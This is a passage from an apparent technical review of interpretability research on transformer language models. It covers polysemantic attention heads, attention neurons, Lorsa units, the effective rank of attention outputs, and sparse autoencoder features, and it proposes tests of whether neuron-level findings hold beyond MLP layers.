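Luger and colleagues describe a head that performs a loose kind of induction on poetry. At "gleam", it attends to the line break after "dream". It matches the vowel sound instead of the word, but then copies the line break as an ordinary induction head would.

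It is harder to say whether one other head is polysemantic. Earlier work had linked it to multiple-choice questions, where it finds the correct option and copies its label. On ordinary text, the head also helps the model repeat sentiment labels and the names of speakers in a dialogue. The copying step is always the same, but different features drive the matching in each case. These features are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix maps them to similar directions. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has one general role, identifying relevant content that the model is about to repeat, but they are not fully convinced. We would call the head polysemantic if we counted the features that make it attend, but we might not if we looked at what it does with them.

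Another head responds to places that don't belong with the rest. The researchers wrote 185 sentences that list five cities as belonging to a country, with one foreign city in each list. In 98 per cent of the sentences, the head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any of the others. Its behaviour was much less clear in ordinary text. In one passage about a trip to Zambia, it attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. An earlier head had added information about Zambia at the position of "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

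Anyone who listed the tokens this head attends to would count "a" as an unrelated trigger. MLP neurons share this problem, since they can also respond to information that attention has brought from other positions. But a head has the problem at both the position it reads from and the position it writes to, because the information at each matters equally.

### Single coordinates as "attention neurons"

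Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, extended the idea of an MLP neuron to single coordinates. Their "attention neuron" is one column of a head's output matrix, and its coefficient is the matching coordinate of the head output. Llama 7B has 131,072 of them. The score of an attention neuron is the increase in the log-probability of the correct answer $w$ when its contribution $v$ joins the residual stream $h$ that enters the layer:

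$$\mathrm{Imp}(v) = \log p(w \mid h + v) - \log p(w \mid h)$$

They tested GPT-2 Large and Llama 7B on questions whose answers were languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers or months. For each question, they zeroed the 200 highest-scoring attention neurons and the 100 highest-scoring MLP neurons. The probability of the correct answer fell by more than 99 per cent on average in both models. Zeroing the same number of random neurons lowered it by only 0.14 per cent.

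The attention half of this result is less meaningful because it depends on the choice of basis. In the earlier example of a head that reads "France" and "capital", the two coordinates contribute 6 and 1 to one entry of the stream before the mixing, and 8 and −1 after it, so the second coordinate then appears to count against the answer. For any single question, we could even choose a basis in which each head's entire output lies along one coordinate, so that one attention neuron per head accounts for the head's whole effect.

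The comparison with random neurons doesn't rule this out, because the 200 largest contributions out of 131,072 should matter far more than random ones in any basis. A better control would randomly rotate the coordinates within each head and repeat the search. If 200 rotated coordinates had as large an effect, the original ones would not be special. The experiment also can't separate the effect of attention from that of the MLPs, because zeroing ten MLP neurons had already cut the average probability in Llama from 21.5 to 9.2 per cent.

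Yu and Ananiadou also note that the scores of the top 200 attention neurons add up to about as much as those of all attention neurons. Comparing these totals overstates how concentrated the knowledge is, because many scores are negative and cancel out positive ones. For languages in Llama, the scores of all attention neurons sum to 6.7 and those of the top 200 to 5.0, but the positive scores alone sum to 30.5, so the top 200 provide only about a sixth of the support for the answer.

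Some attention neurons look meaningful, such as one in layer 23 of Llama that promotes "German", "Greek", "Dutch" and similar words. But this neuron belongs to the head that ranks first for languages, capitals and countries, so many other combinations of that head's coordinates may promote the same kind of word.

The results for whole heads don't have this problem. When Yu and Ananiadou zeroed the ten most important heads for one type of fact in Llama, the probability of the correct answer fell by an average of 48 per cent for that type and by 9 per cent for unrelated types. The model used many of the same heads for facts about languages, capitals and countries. These heads have a recognisable subject, even though their individual coordinates may not.

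### Learned features of head outputs

An SAE can find interpretable features even if the stored coordinates are not interpretable themselves. Kissane and colleagues randomly sampled 30 live features per layer (those active on at least some text) from their SAEs for GPT-2 small. They judged 80 per cent of the features interpretable, with the share ranging from 60 to 97 per cent across layers.

One feature from a smaller model is active when induction suggests that "board" comes next. In a million tokens, the researchers found 68 cases that fit the pattern but did not activate the feature. On inspection, "board" was not a sensible prediction in any of them.

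SAE features also clarified the earlier task with Mary and John, in which several heads pass on a signal about where the repeated name first appeared. Three features in layer 5 suggested that the signal is whether the name came before or after the word "and". The researchers tested this without the SAE by replacing the attention outputs of two layers with outputs from altered prompts. When the altered prompts had different names and extra text but kept the order around "and", 93 per cent of the effect remained. When the only change was replacing "and" with "alongside", 43 per cent remained.

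These features describe what an attention layer writes. They don't explain why its heads attended to the positions they did.

### Low-rank sparse attention

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, designed a learned unit that includes the choice of where to read. Their method, Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention), trains a new attention layer to reproduce the output of the original from the same input. The new layer has far more heads, each of which reads along one direction and writes along one direction. The activation of unit $h$ at position $i$ is

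$$z^h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\,(w^h_v \cdot x_j)$$

where $x_j$ is the input at position $j$ and $A$ holds the unit's attention weights. Like an MLP neuron, the unit adds its activation times a fixed vector, $w^h_o$, to the output. Only the units with the largest activations contribute at each position. For Llama 3.1 8B, about 32,000 units replace the 32 heads in each layer, and 128 of them are active at a time.

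He et al. looked for attention superposition. According to this hypothesis, a model has more attention functions than heads, so one head takes part in several functions and one function can be spread over several heads. To measure the spread, they calculated how much each original head contributes to each learned unit, then counted the fewest heads that together provide at least 90 per cent of that unit's total contribution.

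The main text says that about 25 per cent of units are spread over several heads. The detailed analysis of Pythia 160M in the appendix gives a different figure:

| Original heads needed for 90 per cent of a unit | Share of units |
|---|---|
| One | about 1/2 |
| Two | about 1/4 |
| Three | about 1/8 |
| More than three | about 1/8 |

By this count, about half of the units are spread over several heads. The appendix includes its counting rule, so its figure is the better one to use, but the figure depends on the threshold. For example, a unit that gets 85 per cent of its output from one head and 10 per cent from another counts as spread at a threshold of 90 per cent, but not at 80 per cent.

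A spread unit also isn't always evidence of superposition. For example, one unit that predicts "you" by induction comes almost equally from two induction heads, which may be doing the same job. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* identifies a stronger reason for a model to spread a function. A head computes the value vector at each position from that position alone, so what it copies from one token can't depend on what another token is. Several heads that attend to different tokens can together approximate this dependence, because their outputs can reinforce or cancel each other.

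How widely a function is spread across heads also depends on training. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained existing models further to make their attention sparse. Explaining 90 per cent of a model's behaviour on a copying task then took substantially fewer heads. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (2026) adds that a consistent function may appear only in the sum of several heads' outputs, so an uninterpretable head could be one part of a shared mechanism rather than a mixture of several mechanisms.

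Lorsa units can also work in combination, much as the neurons for "social security" do. On the prompt "36+62=", three units in Llama carry information about the first number. One is active for numbers from 27 to 43, one for numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one for numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions. Three more units identify 62 in the same way.

He and colleagues also used a language model to describe the Lorsa units and score the descriptions, as in the studies of MLP neurons. In 24 comparisons with SAE features in Pythia 160M, Lorsa units scored higher in six and lower in three, with no significant difference in the other 15.

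The units are not fully independent, however, because in Llama each group of 128 shares one set of queries and keys. He et al. tried giving units smaller queries and keys, but the new layer then reproduced the original much less accurately. They suggest that choosing where to attend may need many dimensions even for a single function, since an induction unit, for instance, has to match many possible previous tokens. Researchers writing in Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability journal, took another approach, called multitoken transcoders. Each feature in these networks gets its own weighted mix of the original heads' attention patterns, so it doesn't need its own queries and keys.

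### The dimension of attention outputs

Every result so far depends on how we divide attention into units. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, measured something that doesn't: how many dimensions the outputs occupy. They collected 10 million vectors from each place and subtracted the average. They then calculated the singular values $\sigma_k$, which show how much the vectors vary along each principal direction, and combined them into an effective rank:

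$$p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big)$$

Effective rank ranges from 1, for vectors that vary along only one direction, to 4,096, for vectors that vary equally in all 4,096 directions. Rotating the vectors doesn't change their effective rank. The table gives the effective rank in a middle layer as a percentage of the vector's width.

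| Model and text | Attention output | MLP output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, mixed English | 61 | about 90 | 88 |
| GPT-2, mixed English | 67 | 92 | 85 |
| Pythia 160M, mixed English | 57 | 77 | 86 |
| Pythia 2.8B, mixed English | 65 | 88 | 91 |
| Qwen3 8B, Chinese | 58 | 87 | 77 |
| Qwen3 8B, code | 59 | 85 | 49 |
| Qwen3 4B, mixed English | 44 | 58 | 39 |

Attention outputs have a lower effective rank than MLP outputs in every row. The residual stream is less consistent, and its effective rank falls below that of attention outputs in two rows. A few very strong directions lower the effective rank, so outlier dimensions might explain these exceptions, but this would need testing.

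Wang and colleagues also kept only the strongest directions in each vector and measured how much of the damage from zeroing the whole vector this avoided. In Llama, avoiding 99 per cent of the damage took 39.1 per cent of the dimensions for attention outputs, 95.3 per cent for MLP outputs and 96.9 per cent for the residual stream. The test is probably stricter for attention than for the stream. If zeroing the stream raises the loss by 10 and zeroing one layer's attention output raises it by 0.1, the remaining 1 per cent is 0.1 for the stream but only 0.001 for attention.

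They trace the low rank largely to the output matrix, which shrinks some directions of the head outputs much more than others. This is less certain than the low rank itself, because the basis inside a head is arbitrary, and changing it can move much of the unevenness between the output matrix and the head outputs. Their other explanation, which avoids this problem, is that Llama's 32 heads can each write to only 128 dimensions, so they could fill all 4,096 only if their output spaces didn't overlap at all.

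*How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) reports that, in the layer where two models compress their representations most, attention raised the effective rank of the residual stream by about 5 per cent and the MLP lowered it by about 7 per cent. This does not necessarily contradict the results above, because an update with few dimensions can raise the stream's effective rank if it adds variation where the stream has little. For example, a stream with singular values of 4 and 1 has an effective rank of 1.65. An update along the second direction alone could raise the 1 to 3, which would raise the effective rank to 1.98.

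The low dimension also affects SAEs. Wang and colleagues trained SAEs on Llama with 32,768 features, about 64 of them active at a time. In these SAEs, 55 to 76 per cent of the features for attention outputs were dead, compared with at most 8 per cent for the residual stream. When the researchers initialised the features in the directions where attention outputs vary most, nearly all of them stayed alive. Together with a modified optimiser, this initialisation reduced the share of dead features in a million-feature SAE from 87 per cent to below 1 per cent. A high number of dead features is therefore mostly a fault of the SAE's training and doesn't show that attention outputs contain few concepts. As with dead neurons, though, explanation coverage depends on whether dead features are counted.

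These results don't show what a single coordinate of the attention output responds to. A tilted plane in three-dimensional space has only two dimensions, yet all three coordinates vary along it. Similarly, every coordinate of the attention output can be active, but many will carry overlapping information.

### Which MLP findings have a counterpart

The clearest parallel with the neuron findings is that many whole attention heads also respond to unrelated things. The rates for heads and neurons aren't comparable, because a head has many more dimensions than a neuron and the 90 per cent figure comes from one small model. As with neurons, some triggers that look unrelated may share a word form. Small groups of Lorsa's arithmetic units can also separate things that the individual units don't distinguish, as small groups of neurons can.

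We have no good evidence that single coordinates of head outputs detect concepts better than random directions do. Yu and Ananiadou's attention neurons are the closest candidates, and an easy test would be to rotate each head's output and compare the new coordinates with the original ones. In ordinary attention, the architecture gives no reason to expect the original coordinates to do better.

The finding that a few detectors can cover much of a list of concepts doesn't carry over to attention heads in the same form. A neuron that detects "school" covers one word, but an induction head can copy any word in the text, so it would cover either every word on the list or none. A list of operations, such as copying a repeated phrase or finding the item that doesn't belong, would suit heads better. Kissane and colleagues recorded many such roles in GPT-2 small, but they had no fixed list to measure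 coverage against.

Automated descriptions work about as well for Lorsa units as for SAE features, but the usual test covers only how active a unit is at each token. A head can be equally active at two tokens while reading from quite different places. For Lorsa units, He and colleagues also had the language model predict how much each earlier token contributes to the activation, which is closer to the test a description of a head would have to pass.

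## Features learned from the residual stream

Most researchers who study the residual stream now train an SAE on it and describe the SAE's features instead of the stream's coordinates. Others do the same with attention outputs. This avoids relying on the stream's arbitrary basis, because the features don't depend on how the stream is rotated. For the same reason, a feature with a clear meaning is not evidence that any single coordinate has one.

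Explanation coverage also means something different for SAE features than for MLP neurons, because the researcher chooses how many features an SAE has, while the model's design fixes the number of neurons. Even if 80 per cent of the features from one training run have good descriptions, those features may leave out much of what the residual stream contains.

### Features against coordinates

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They trained SAEs mainly on the residual streams of two small Pythia models and scored the features much as Bills and colleagues had scored neurons, using five strongly activating text fragments and five random ones for each feature. They also applied this scoring to the stored coordinates, random directions, principal components and independent components (directions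 along which the activations are as statistically independent as possible).

In the early layers of Pythia 70M, the learned features scored far higher than any alternative. Independent components had caught up by the second-to-last layer, and in the last layer the learned features scored only slightly higher than the alternatives. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that later features may be more complex, or may be easier to explain by their effect on the output, which this test does not measure.

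However, "far higher" is a relative claim. The paper lists the first five features of one SAE, in arbitrary order, and their scores range from −0.11 to 0.57. The average is 0.31, a correlation that accounts for about a tenth of the variance.

Cunningham and colleagues found the residual stream's coordinates no easier to describe than random directions, as the architecture would lead us to expect. The comparison used only 150 units per method and averaged their scores, so it could have missed a few exceptional coordinates. But it suggests that the second claim about MLP neurons, that stored units do better than random directions, does not hold for typical coordinates of this stream.

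An apostrophe feature shows how features differ from coordinates. The feature was active mostly on apostrophes and more weakly on some other punctuation, and removing it mainly made "s" less likely as the next token. The coordinate that best represented apostrophes also had many of them among its highest values, but its middle and lower values came from other tokens. The SAE had at least two more apostrophe features, one for words such as "we'll" and one for words such as "don't", so a researcher looking for a single apostrophe feature would find several partial ones.

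The same method worked less well on MLP activations. It found many features that were easier to describe than the neurons, but many others never activated. In an SAE with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half might be active enough to describe, leaving fewer usable features than neurons. Early layers were the exception. Part of the problem was that the SAE used the same matrix to encode and decode. With separate matrices, fewer features were dead. These dead features, like those for attention outputs, reflect the training method at least as much as the layer.

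The share of describable features was also a poor guide to how much of the stream an SAE captures. SAEs with fewer features than the stream has coordinates scored about as well per feature as larger ones, but they rebuilt the vectors less accurately.

### Overlap between concepts

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) tested polysemanticity more directly in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*. They used labelled texts and words, such as news articles on four subjects, to compare SAE features with what they call the base model's neurons. These "neurons" are coordinates of the residual stream after the last layer, so the study did not test MLP neurons.

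For each class, they listed the 80 units with the highest average activation, then calculated what share of all the listed units appeared on every list. For four parts of speech in Gemma 2 2B, the share was about 38 per cent for coordinates and 18 per cent for an SAE with about 16,000 features. Outlier dimensions could account for some of the overlap, as in the earlier study of ranges by Haider and colleagues.

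Their second measure uses the whole distribution of a unit's activations in each class. It is based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the entropy $H$ of the pooled distribution $M$ with the average entropy of the $k$ separate ones:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

$D$ is 0 if a unit's activations are distributed identically in every class and 1 if the distributions do not overlap. The table gives the average over all units in Gemma.

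| Labels | Coordinates | SAE, 16,000 features | SAE, 65,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| News subjects | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Emotions | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Encyclopedia topics | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Named entities | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

The SAE features separate the classes better than the coordinates do in every row, but one scoring rule favours them. A unit whose activations all come from one class scores 1, so a feature that is active on a single news article counts as perfectly selective. If three in ten features were like this and the rest scored no better than the coordinates, the average for news subjects would still rise from 0.37 to 0.56.

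The intervention tests are less open to this objection because they left out features that were active on fewer than a tenth of a class's examples. Fereidouni and colleagues tried to stop Gemma and a second model from recognising one class while preserving their ability to recognise the others. When they weakened each unit only at values typical of the target class, SAE features gave more selective results than coordinates in 38 of 40 comparisons. When they set whole units to zero, SAE features gave more selective results in only 19 of 40. Many SAE features evidently still respond to several classes, though at different strengths.

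More features did not always help. In an earlier version of the paper, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) also tested positive and negative film reviews from the SST-2 dataset. The SAE with 16,000 features scored 0.39, the larger one 0.22, and the coordinates 0.18.

### The same feature at several layers

An MLP neuron exists in only one layer, but the residual stream can carry the same information through many layers. SAEs for different layers may each have a feature for that information, and matching those features is difficult.

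Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, avoided the matching problem by training one SAE on vectors from every layer. The SAE treats each layer's vector as a separate example and may use 32 features for each. Lawson and colleagues expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on in every later layer.

To test this, they treated the layer $L$ at which a feature is active as a random variable, weighted by the strength of the activation. They then compared how much $L$ varies for one feature $J$ on one token $T$ with how much it varies for that feature over all tokens:

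$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(L \mid J, T)]}{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(L \mid J)]}$$

A feature that is equally active at layers 2 and 6 on every token has a ratio of 1. If it is instead active only at layer 2 on half of its tokens and only at layer 6 on the rest, the ratio is 0, although its overall spread is the same. The observed ratios were about 1 to 10 per cent. Over many tokens, however, a typical feature was spread widely across layers, and its variance was 54 to 88 per cent of the variance of all features pooled together. Most features are therefore active at different layers on different tokens, but rarely at several layers on the same token.

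This doesn't necessarily mean that later layers erase the information. The stream's vectors grow longer with depth, and Lawson and colleagues rescaled them before training. A feature that a layer writes with a strength of 5 makes up a tenth of a vector of length 50, but only a fortieth once the vector has grown to 200, and it may no longer rank among the 32 strongest features. Lawson and colleagues also translated each layer's vectors towards the form they take at the last layer, and the overall pattern remained.

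Recurring features also make totals for the stream hard to interpret, because adding up the features of separate SAEs for each layer could count one concept many times. The same repetition can inflate circuits in the stream. A total of MLP neurons at least counts each unit only once.

### Coverage where the concepts are known

Nobody has a complete list of the concepts in ordinary text, so in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used two small transformers trained on game records, one on chess and the other on Othello. The models' input contains only the moves, but the moves and the rules together determine which piece is on each square. For chess, this gives 768 properties (12 kinds of piece on 64 squares), such as "there is a white knight on f3".

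They trained more than 500 SAEs for each game on the residual stream after the sixth of eight layers. For each property $g$, they found the feature $i$ and activation threshold $t$ that best detect it, and averaged the F1 scores:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\ \max_{i,\,t}\ F_1(i, t;\, g)$$

Coverage measures average quality, so a coverage of 0.5 could mean that half the properties have a perfect detector or that all of them have a mediocre one. A second score, reconstruction, uses features in combination. It predicts that a property is present if any feature with a precision of at least 0.95 for that property is active.

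| | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best SAE, model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Best SAE, trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

(The paper's appendix gives lower chess figures for the trained model, 0.41 and 0.67.)

The linear probes, which are trained on labelled positions, can recover almost the whole board from the residual stream. Single features capture it much less well, mainly because many of them represent combinations, such as a pawn on e4 together with a knight on f3. If ten features each detected a different tenth of the positions with a knight on f3, with no false positives, each would have an F1 score of only 0.18, but together they would detect every case. This resembles the fifth claim about MLP neurons, that a small group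 can detect something its individual members cannot. However, the individual neurons for "social security" also respond to unrelated text, whereas each of these features misses many of the relevant positions.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested properties that matter for strategy, and here the model with random weights is a revealing baseline:

| Property of the chess position | Linear probe | Best feature, trained model | Best feature, random weights |
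|---|---|---|---|
| The player to move is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| An en passant capture is legal | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| The player to move still has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| The player to move can give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| The player to move has a fork | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| A piece is pinned | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

A model that has learned nothing scores 0.93 for the queen, probably because queens tend to disappear late in the game, so a score of 0.96 is only a small improvement. The score of 0.54 for giving check may be no better than chance, since a unit that is always active gets an F1 score of 0.52 on any property that holds in 35 per cent of positions.

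The study has no figures for the stream's 512 raw coordinates, so it doesn't show how much the SAEs improved on them. Its numbers also don't transfer directly to language. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) found that many more features are active at once in an Othello model than in language models. SAEs are based on the assumption that few features are active at once, so they may do worse on board games than on text.

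### Describable features in random models

On ordinary text, SAE features from a model with random weights score much closer to those from a trained model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with randomised weights. A language model described 100 features from each SAE, then used each description to predict which tokens in a text activate the feature.

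In many settings, the scores for the random models were close to those for the trained ones, and the gap narrowed as model size increased. As a control, the researchers replaced each token's embedding with new random noise every time the token appeared, and the scores fell nearly to chance. The descriptions thus depend on the model receiving consistent information about the tokens, and very little on how it processes that information.

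A random transformer still passes on the identity of each token, and a feature for one token is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues found evidence of this when they measured how widely each feature's activations were spread across tokens. The spread grew from layer to layer in trained models, while features in random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens. This may also explain why random models did so badly on most of the chess properties, since no single token in a game record shows that a knight is attacking both a queen and a rook. Heap and colleagues' own explanation is that concepts in language tend to be rare, which suits an SAE, whereas useful concepts in a board game need not be rare.

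High explanation coverage for residual features can therefore come from the text alone. The same caution applies to the token detectors among MLP neurons.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model but randomised part of the SAE. In one version, the features' directions were random and fixed. In another, they could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. A third version had a random, fixed encoder. On the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, these baselines scored 0.87 for automated descriptions, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. They scored 0.69 compared with 0.72 for detecting concepts with a few features, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 for editing single facts.

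These results undermine the metrics, but the baselines are not fully random. The versions with restricted directions still learn when each feature should be active, and the second version can also adjust its directions considerably. For example, the sum of 0.8 times a random unit vector and 0.6 times a meaningful one at right angles to it meets the restriction. Its cosine similarity with the meaningful direction is 0.6, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. An SAE could therefore learn a good deal while staying close to its random starting directions.

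### Different seeds, different features

A trained model's MLP neurons are fixed, so two teams studying them study the same units, but SAE features can differ each time an SAE is trained. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched the two SAEs' features one to one and counted a pair as shared if its encoder directions and its decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

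By this measure, two SAEs with 32,768 features for an MLP layer of Pythia 160M shared 42 per cent of them, and two with 131,000 features for an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent. Among nine SAEs for the Pythia layer, about 35 per cent of the features in a given SAE had no counterpart in the other eight. SAEs shared fewer features when they were larger and more when they were trained for longer. An older type of SAE that penalises total activity was more consistent than the type that keeps a fixed number of features active.

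Both headline figures come from MLP layers, but Paulo and Belrose also compared SAEs for different parts of the model. In GPT-2 and the SmolLM family of small language models, SAEs for MLP layers agreed with each other more than SAEs for the residual stream did, but in Pythia they did not. Whether residual stream features are less reproducible therefore depends on the model.

Many unshared features were easy to describe. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of U.S. Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1. Its closest match in the other SAE was a poorly described feature for fragments of words. A single SAE therefore misses concepts that another would find, so its concept coverage understates what the activations contain.

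Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a partial defence of SAE features in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. Across many seeds, models and layers, the features that reappeared carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable features individually had little effect and responded mostly to rare surface forms. Experiments on artificial data also showed that SAEs can learn the same subspace but divide it into different features.

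This could happen if a concept occupies a plane, with different values lying in different directions. One SAE might cover the plane with three features at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with features at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Both can reconstruct every point in the plane, but each feature is 60 degrees from its closest match in the other SAE, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so Paulo and Belrose's rule would count none of them as shared. Agreement on the plane may be enough for questions about coverage, but it isn't enough for questions about polysemanticity, because the range of values each feature responds to depends on where the SAE happened to place its directions.

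### What SAEs leave out

SAEs never rebuild the stream perfectly, and the error can matter to the model. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the stream at one layer of Pythia 70M with the SAE's version, perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Lawson and colleagues report two measures of the error for their multi-layer SAEs:

| Model | Variance left unexplained | Increase in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|
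| Pythia 410M | 8% | 0.41 |
| GPT-2 small | 9% | 0.76 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 21% | 1.48 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30% | 0.35 |

An increase of 0.35 in the loss multiplies perplexity by about 1.4, and an increase of 1.48 multiplies it by more than four. The SAE for Llama leaves three times as much variance unexplained as the one for GPT-2, but increases the loss by less than half as much. The share of variance that an SAE explains is therefore a poor measure of how much useful information it has kept.

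Explained variance can be an even worse measure of concept coverage. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. Some features were thousands of times more common than others, to imitate the uneven frequencies in real models. Four types of SAE each explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three of them found only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, and the fourth found 43 per cent. Nearly all the features they found were among the most common. If real SAEs behave the same way, the concepts they miss are mostly rare ones, and a linear probe trained on labelled examples is a better way to check whether the residual stream represents a particular rare concept.

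## How to test whether the findings carry over

A linear probe can show whether a part of the model represents a concept, but not whether a single coordinate in that part does. Probes also succeed too easily to rank the parts. For example, Wilam trained probes on the residual stream of a code model to distinguish real Python constructs from the same words in other roles, and their median accuracy was already 0.998 at the earliest trained checkpoint. A decisive test has to score single coordinates, using the same concepts and rules in every part of the model, and compare them with coordinates in a rotated basis. Nobody appears to have done this for MLP activations, head outputs and the residual stream together.

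### Three hypotheses

The everywhere hypothesis is that stored numbers are natural units in every part of a transformer, so the findings about MLP neurons also hold for head outputs and residual coordinates. The nonlinearity hypothesis is that the findings hold only where an elementwise operation, one that acts on each number separately, fixes the basis. In an ordinary transformer, this happens only in the MLP activations. The optimiser hypothesis, which goes back to a suspicion of Elhage and colleagues, is that the Adam optimiser aligns concepts with stored coordinates even where the architecture does not.

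The table gives each hypothesis's predictions for how well the best single coordinates detect concepts. The first word in each cell applies to the stored basis, and the second applies to the same activations after a random rotation.

| Hypothesis | Optimiser | MLP activations | Head outputs | Residual coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | any | high, low | high, low | high, low |
| Nonlinearity | any | high, low | low, low | low, low |
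| Optimiser | Adam | high, low | high, low | high, low |
| Optimiser | one that ignores the basis | high, low | low, low | low, low |

The everywhere and optimiser hypotheses predict the same results in a model trained with Adam, and the optimiser and nonlinearity hypotheses predict the same results in a model trained without it, so a study of a single trained model can't distinguish all three. The predictions are the same for attention outputs as for residual coordinates because attention outputs share the residual stream's basis.

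All three hypotheses predict an advantage for stored MLP neurons, so the MLP is a useful check on the method. If the test finds no advantage there, it is probably too weak to find one elsewhere. A score that is high both before and after rotation would fit none of the hypotheses and would mean that the measure finds concepts in any basis.

The prediction for head outputs under Adam is less certain than the others. In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) trained copies of a transformer that initially computed the same function but had rotated query and key coordinates. The copies diverged at the first step under Adam, and by the end of training the products of their query and key matrices differed by 56 per cent. They stayed together under gradient descent. Value and output matrices also affect the model only through their product, so training with Adam should depend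 on their basis too, but this does not show that Adam gives any value coordinate a meaning.

### Calibrated concept profiles

The best starting point is the protocol in *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, November 2026). It measures how MLP neurons respond to named Python constructs, and it corrects several weaknesses in Wilam's earlier studies of code models.

Wilam begins by declaring what the prompts should look like. A program writes each one, drawing variable names, nesting, length and neighbouring code at the rates found in 253,398 public Python files. It logs every choice, so other researchers can describe the prompts exactly or draw new ones. There are three sets:

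- **Set A** contains the construct in its role, such as a real "for" loop.
- **Set B** contains the same word in another role, such as "for" in a comment or a string.
- **Set C** is ordinary code, which shows how each neuron normally behaves.

The activation comes from the construct's first token. Wilam expresses it in units of the neuron's own spread on set C, at a similar kind of position, and subtracts the average for set B from the average for set A:

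$$\pi_i = \operatorname*{mean}_{A}\left(\frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right) - \operatorname*{mean}_{B}\left(\frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are its mean and spread on set C. If a neuron has a spread of 0.5 and averages 4.5 on real loops and 3.5 on "for" in comments, its entry is 2. The list of entries for all neurons is the construct's profile.

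Wilam then draws sets A and B a second time, with the same basic code shapes but new surroundings, and computes the profile again. The distance between the two profiles is the noise unit:

$$d = \sqrt{2(1-\cos)}$$

where cos is their cosine similarity. For a similarity of 0.986, $d$ is about 0.17. A difference between two constructs or two training checkpoints counts for little unless it is well above that.

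The main results come from OpenCoder-1.5B, an open model with 147,456 MLP neurons. Wilam built prompts for 188 constructs, of which 169 had a consistent enough first token to study. Nine checks test the prompts and the arithmetic before anyone interprets a profile:

| Check | Result on OpenCoder-1.5B |
|---|---|
| Do two draws give the same profile? | median cosine 0.986 |
| How many prompts does a stable profile need? | median 56 of 720 |
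| Does prompt length matter? | for a median of 2.4% of neurons, but 55% for "with" |
| Does the mix of surrounding code matter? | yes, by a median of 2.34 noise units |
| Are the error intervals wide enough? | typically, but too narrow for 33 constructs |
| Do sets A and B have the same neighbouring constructs? | no, for all eight constructs tested |
| Does a profile remain if the A and B labels are shuffled? | the real one is 10.7 times the null's 95th percentile |
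| Do two halves of one set produce a profile? | the real one is 12.8 times the null's 95th percentile |
| Does the minimum allowed spread matter? | barely, by 0.004 noise units |

The two tests against a null are pass-or-fail, while the others limit what a researcher can conclude. For example, the mix of surrounding code changes a profile more than redrawing the prompts does, so a comparison between components has to use exactly the same prompts for each.

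Wilam calls the 5 per cent of neurons with the largest entries the construct's carriers. The carriers from the two draws overlapped by about 0.84 in trained models and 0.28 in an untrained one. *Representational drift in a code model* (2026), Wilam's companion paper, uses the 0.16 that did not overlap in trained models as the noise level for changes in a construct's carriers.

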